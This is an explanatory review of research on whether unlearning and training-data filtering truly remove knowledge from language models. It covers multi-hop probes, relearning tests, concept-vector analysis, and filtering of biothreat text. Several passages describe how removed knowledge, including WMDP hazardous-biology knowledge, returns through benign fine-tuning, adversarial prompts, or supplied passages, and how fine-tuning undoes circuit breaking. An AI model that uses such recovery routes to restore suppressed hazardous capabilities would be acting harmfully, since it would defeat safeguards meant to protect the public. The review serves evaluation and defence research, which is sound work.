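A multi-hop question can reveal residue or a second route if the forgotten fact is one of its steps. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six unlearning methods on Llama 3.1 8B and on Qwen3 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. They had GPT-4o write questions based on Wikidata facts and the Harry Potter books without stating the forgotten fact. One question asks on which continent Louis Joseph held citizenship. To answer it, the model has to know that he was a citizen of France, which the question doesn't mention.

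They measured forgetting as the share of its original accuracy that a model lost:

forgetting = 1 − (accuracy after unlearning / accuracy before)

A model that drops from 80 to 20 percent correct therefore scores 75 percent. The table gives Llama's scores for three methods. The task vector method measures how further training on the forget set changes the model's weights, then subtracts that change from the original weights.

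| Question | What the model has to do | NPO | Task vector | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Recall the fact | 72% | 59% | 22% |
| Chain | Follow one fact to another | 61% | 64% | 33% |
| Rule | Apply a general rule to a case | 63% | 53% | 7% |
| Alias | Transfer a fact between two names for one thing | 60% | 40% | 82% |
| Overlap | Combine several conditions | 44% | 69% | 88% |
| Elimination | Rule out alternatives | 31% | 35% | 81% |
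| Backward | Reason from a false consequence to a false premise | 27% | 28% | 11% |

A developer who tested the task vector method only on direct and chain questions would have overestimated how much the model had forgotten. But no question type was the hardest to suppress for every method. RMU, for example, did badly on direct questions and well on elimination ones, while NPO did the reverse.

Models showed less forgetting on chain questions than on direct ones in 10 of the 18 combinations of model and method, and more in the other 8, so chain questions did not consistently reveal more knowledge. This is somewhat surprising, since edits to GPT-J's shallow layers often failed when the model had to infer the subject. One possible reason is that unlearning methods can change many layers, possibly affecting both places where a model retrieves facts.

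Right answers to these questions suggest, but don't prove, that some of the knowledge remains. A model that has forgotten Louis Joseph's citizenship might still guess "Europe" from his name, and an elimination question may rule out so many alternatives that the model can answer with little knowledge of the fact. The scores also depend on how a model handles each form of question. After one method, which shifts the model's attention away from important words in the forget set, Llama's accuracy rose by 55 percent on rule questions and 44 percent on backward ones. Unlearning can't have taught it the facts, so it must have changed how the model responds to such questions.

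Qian and colleagues also applied three recovery tests that give the model no new information about the forgotten facts. These restored between 0 and 96 percent of the lost answers, depending on the model, method and test. The recovery rate was higher for multi-hop questions than for direct ones in 40 of 54 comparisons, though often by only a few percentage points. Recovery without new information is better evidence that some of the knowledge remains in the model than a correct answer to a single multi-hop question.

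In *GONE*, Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026) ran a similar evaluation on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They used only direct questions for unlearning, then tested the models on paraphrases, inverse questions, and questions with two or three steps. An inverse question swaps the given information and the answer, for example by asking who won a prize instead of which prize someone won.

The researchers scored answers by how much of the expected wording was missing. Before any unlearning, Mistral's answers to multi-hop questions already lacked 58 percent of it, compared with 11 percent for Llama, so Mistral's scores after unlearning make it look as if it forgot more than it did. To correct for this, the next table shows how much of its original performance each model lost. NEDS, the researchers' own method, combines NPO with training that preserves closely related facts.

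| Model and method | Direct | Paraphrase | Inverse | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, NPO | 61% | 55% | 13% | 33% |
| Llama, NEDS | 100% | 100% | 70% | 100% |
| Mistral, gradient ascent | 98% | 96% | −7% | 47% |
| Mistral, NPO | 99% | 99% | 58% | 100% |
| Mistral, NEDS | 100% | 100% | 31% | 100% |

Forgetting carried over to paraphrases but much less to inverse questions. The answer to an inverse question uses different tokens, so the model may have learned only to avoid the original answer. Or it may have stored the fact separately in each direction. Either way, the knowledge was still there, and the model is unlikely to have derived the answer, because an inverse question is about the same fact.

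The multi-hop scores are harder to interpret. Dahal and colleagues give the example of asking which physicist who developed relativity won a Nobel Prize. A model that had forgotten the prize could still answer "Einstein" from the mention of relativity alone.

The perfect scores for NEDS are also a little suspicious. A model that had never learned the facts would sometimes guess right, especially when the answer is a country. This model's answers share no wording with the right ones, which suggests that it has learned to avoid them. That would also explain why it still answered many inverse questions.

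### Whether connections protect a fact

If a fact has many connections to others, a model may have more ways to reach it after unlearning. Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, tested this on Harry Potter and on US senators from 2000 to 2010, using four models with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters. They drew a network for each subject by linking characters or politicians that appear together in the source texts, then scored each prompt by the names it contains:

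score = sum over names of (times mentioned × 0.85^*d*)

Here *d* is the number of links between a name and the nearest major figure. A prompt that mentions Harry and a minor character two links away from him, once each, scores 1 + 0.85², or about 1.72.

Before unlearning, models recalled facts more often when the prompt had a higher score, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.51. Shah and colleagues then compared two unlearning methods. The first trains the model to continue prompts about the subject with generic text, and it weakened the correlations to between 0.16 and 0.33. The second combines gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's other outputs, and it made the correlations negative, between −0.14 and −0.25. The researchers conclude that the first method leaves the connections between facts intact and the second damages them.

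To test for a causal effect, they rewrote prompts to name more people or things without changing the question. This raised recall from 11 to 69 percent after unlearning with the first method, but lowered it from 13 to 4 percent after gradient ascent. However, the score measures the wording of a prompt, not how a fact is connected inside the model. The extra names could have raised recall by giving the model more clues. After gradient ascent, they may act as triggers for a bad answer, as some words did after RMU.

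After gradient ascent, the prompt style with the highest average score produced more recall than the plain question in all eight combinations of subject and model, which also conflicts with a simple negative effect. The study is good evidence that the clues in a question affect what a model recalls after unlearning, but weaker evidence about whether well-connected facts are more or less likely to survive.

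### Concept vectors after unlearning

Researchers can look for residue in the weights directly. An MLP's output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

output = *m*₁*v*₁ + *m*₂*v*₂ + …

The input determines the activations *m*, while the vectors *v* are part of the weights. Multiplying one of these vectors by the table that turns hidden states into token scores shows which tokens the vector makes more likely. If the highest-scoring tokens clearly belong to one subject, as "Harry", "Hog" and "wand" do, *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) calls the vector a concept vector.

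The researchers had GPT-4 search Llama 2 7B and OLMo 7B for clear examples of concept vectors, then checked the best candidates by hand. They kept a vector only if adding random noise to it changed the model's answers about its concept but not about other concepts. This left 285 concept vectors, all in the middle and upper layers.

Hong and colleagues then made the models unlearn the concepts and compared each vector's top 200 tokens before and after. They scored the overlap by dividing the number of tokens the two lists share by the number that appear in at least one of them. The table converts the average scores into the approximate number of tokens that stayed in the top 200.

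| Method | Tokens unchanged, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, DPO and NPO | 196 to 199 |
| Standard RMU | 200 |
| Enhanced RMU | 168 to 171 |
| MEMIT, a knowledge editing method | 149 to 179 |
| Adding noise to the concept vector itself | 9 to 22 |

Most methods changed the models' answers but hardly changed the vectors, and part of the change in answers was general damage. After a version of gradient ascent, the similarity between Llama's new and original answers fell to 0.13 for the target concept, but it also fell to 0.24 for other concepts. Adding noise to the one vector was much more selective, with similarities of 0.53 and 0.95. But it left about half of the original performance on the target concept, so other weights must hold some of the knowledge too.

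A model may be unable to use a concept vector that is still intact. EMBER, for example, can block access to a concept by changing only the embeddings, which would leave every concept vector in place. For ten concepts that Hong and colleagues examined more closely, one unlearning method reduced the vectors' average activation from 2.50 to 2.14, and another reduced it to 1.42. The models were therefore still using the vectors, though less strongly. Most of the adversarial prompts that Hong and colleagues tried raised the activation again.

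Questions in a less widely used language activated the vectors much less than English questions did, even before unlearning (1.51 compared with 2.50). The model may partly rely on other weights when it answers in that language, so removing an English concept vector might not be enough to unlearn the concept.

### Retraining as a test of erasure

A relearning test is misleading if the retraining itself teaches the missing facts. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoided this by retraining a model on some of the forgotten facts and testing it on others that it couldn't infer from them. For instance, learning the year of one historical event doesn't reveal the year of another.

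They define complete removal in terms of what the weights reveal. Let *Y* be the answer to a question, *θ* the original weights and *U*(*θ*) the weights after unlearning. The method has removed the answer if:

*I*(*U*(*θ*); *Y*) = 0

*I* is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948, the weights after unlearning should be the same, apart from chance variation in training. The definition applies only to answers that are practically impossible to guess from other knowledge, so it doesn't cover facts that can be derived.

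In their main experiments, Deeb and Roger used Llama 3 8B and 157 test questions at a time, after retraining on 628 others. The subjects included historical dates, general knowledge and WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge, from which they removed overlapping questions. They then calculated:

recovery = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

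For facts learned in the original training, models recovered at least 88 percent of their original accuracy after gradient-based unlearning, RMU or training on wrong answers, as long as unlearning had not badly damaged other knowledge. Most of the information had therefore remained in the weights. The figure slightly overstates recovery because it counts lucky guesses as recovered knowledge. If the original model scored 60 percent on questions with four options, 88 percent recovery would mean a score of about 53 percent. Guessing alone would score 25 percent, so the model would have recovered 28 of the 35 points above chance, or 80 percent.

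Their results also suggest that unlearning looks more robust on facts recently added through fine-tuning. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) likewise found that models that process images and text forget their original knowledge more slowly than fine-tuned facts. Unlearning tests that use facts about invented people may therefore be too easy.

Researchers later tested which kinds of retraining bring facts back. In tests with the BLUR benchmark, text on the same topic had worked best. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) point out that BLUR's sets of text differed in size, so models trained for more steps on some than on others. When they allowed the same number of steps for each set and recorded the best result, related text lost most of its advantage. On Harry Potter, even meaningless filler text worked about as well.

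They then compared topic with sentence structure, using fictional authors from the TOFU benchmark. They made Llama 2 7B forget ten authors and tested whether it could give an author's full name from a place and date of birth. One retraining set contained other questions about the same authors. The second asked for the full names of different authors, in the same form as the test questions. To compare two sentences, Yoon and colleagues counted the single-character changes needed to turn one into the other:

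similarity = 1 − (changes needed / length of the longer sentence)

The questions about different authors were worded more like the test questions (average similarity 0.45) than the questions about the same authors were (0.23), and they restored more names with all three unlearning methods. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, they restored names quickly, while the questions about the same authors restored none.

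This is striking because the questions about the same authors contained the missing names. One asked where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born, with the answer Kuwait City. Training on that still didn't help the model name the author born in Kuwait City, much as forgetting in *GONE* often failed to carry over to inverse questions. Most likely, unlearning had taught the model not to answer questions of one form, and training on that form reversed this. Paraphrasing the forget set in varied ways before unlearning made the names harder to restore, which supports this explanation.

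### A network small enough to read

In a large model, researchers can rarely see exactly where a fact is stored. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, therefore used two-layer networks whose weights they could read directly. They trained each network to recognise when a logical formula is true, such as:

(*a* and *b* and *c* and *d*) or (*e* and *f* and *g* and *h*)

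Each bracket is a clause and stands for one concept. Some neurons in the first layer have large positive weights on a clause's variables, so the clause is visible in the weights. The researchers erased one clause, then retrained the network until it recognised that clause at least 80 percent of the time or had made 60 passes through the data.

| Method | Passes needed, training on the erased clause | Training only on other clauses | Distance from original weights |
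|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 7 | 37, but only 46% of runs succeeded | 0.000 to 0.002 |
| Task vector | 10 | 14, with 83% of runs succeeding | 0.004 to 0.017 |
| Distillation | 17 | No runs succeeded | 0.99 to 1.01 |

The distance is 0 if the weights still point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. Gradient ascent and task vectors barely changed the weights that encoded the clause, and the network could often recognise the clause again without seeing another example. In distillation, a new network learns to imitate the old one on data that leaves out the erased clause, so it never acquires the old encoding and cannot restore it.

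Kodama and colleagues also found that retraining moved the weights almost entirely along the same line as erasure had. They interpret this as a tendency to return to the original encoding, but part of the result may come from the simplicity of the task. The variables in a clause are interchangeable, so training tends to change their weights by similar amounts, and any two such changes lie along nearly the same line. The measure also does not distinguish between weights moving back and moving further away. The recovery times and distances are stronger evidence of residue, though a language model's knowledge is far less neatly arranged than these clauses.

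### Leaving hazardous text out of training

Filtering tries to prevent a model from storing hazardous knowledge in any form by removing relevant documents before training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering for text related to biological threats. They measured knowledge using WMDP's biology questions, after removing some that models could answer by exploiting patterns in the options. (In the original set, always choosing the longest answer gives a score of 46 percent.)

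The filtered models scored about as low as guessing when they judged each answer separately, with no apparent loss of unrelated knowledge. They also resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as the best methods applied after training could withstand. Circuit breaking trains a model to scramble its hidden states on harmful text. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles, which teach nothing about the subject, quickly undid circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models' scores. The circuit-breaking models therefore still had the knowledge, while the filtered ones seem never to have learned much of it.

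A filter can still depend on particular wording. O'Brien and colleagues first searched for listed keywords, and about 92 percent of documents passed without further checks because they contained too few. A document that described a hazard in ordinary words could have passed too. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that unwanted text often appears inside harmless documents, so removing whole documents also discards good data. It adds that early language models sometimes gained knowledge that seemed to be missing from their training data. They may have learned it from text nobody had noticed, or inferred it from other facts.

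How well filtering works also depends on what the developer wants to prevent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that filtering seems to work better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, whereas a model can pick up a tendency such as rudeness from almost anywhere.

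Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with unlearning during training, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. They removed the most medical fifth of the training text and, once every 50 training steps, applied gradient ascent to some of the removed documents. They then counted how much medical text each model needed before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. For models with about a billion parameters, the results were:

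| Method | Medical text needed (millions of tokens) |
|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 0.10 |
| Filtering, then RMU | 0.15 |
| Filtering individual tokens | 0.23 |
| Filtering with gradient ascent during training | 2.09 |

The combined method required about 20 times as much text as filtering alone, and its advantage grew with model size. But 2.09 million tokens is about 0.01 percent of what the model had trained on. Filtering looks much worse in these figures than in those of O'Brien and colleagues, partly because the two sets of figures measure different things. A model can get better at predicting medical articles by learning their style and vocabulary, without learning enough medicine to answer questions.

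Filtering doesn't stop a model from using text that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues gave filtered models 1,000 questions, each with a passage containing the answer, the models did well. Circuit breaking reduced this ability, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination resisted fine-tuning and supplied passages together. Barez and colleagues also warn that a model can obtain missing knowledge through online search.

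O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find a passage by searching gets little extra help from a model that repeats it. This argument is convincing for a single readable passage, but less so if the model can combine many sources or explain technical text that the person wouldn't understand.

### When a derivation is too hard to complete

Removing stored hazardous knowledge might make a model safer even if the model could in principle derive it. A long derivation gives the model many chances to make a mistake. If each step succeeds 90 percent of the time and any mistake ruins the result, a two-step derivation succeeds 81 percent of the time and a 20-step one only 12 percent. A user who doesn't know the subject may also be unable to tell a correct result from a wrong one.

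Some facts can't be inferred from others, such as the year the World Health Organization was founded, and much practical knowledge in science comes from experiments. Removing such facts can protect against misuse even if the model keeps the general principles. The experiments with invented facts also suggest that models often fail to combine separately learned facts when they can't write out the steps.

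But the protection weakens as models become more reliable. If each step succeeds 99 percent of the time, the 20-step derivation succeeds 82 percent of the time. Models that reason in writing can also check their work and try again, so they may succeed more often than that. *REDaCT* (2026) therefore defines unlearning for such models as removing the information from both their answers and their written reasoning, and aims to prevent indirect reconstruction there.

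Forcing a model to derive an answer improves safety, but how much depends on the subject and on how well the model reasons. A useful test would compare a filtered model with an unfiltered one on harmless questions that need more and more steps, with and without written reasoning. Developers would have to repeat the test for each new model, because it may easily derive answers that an earlier model could not.
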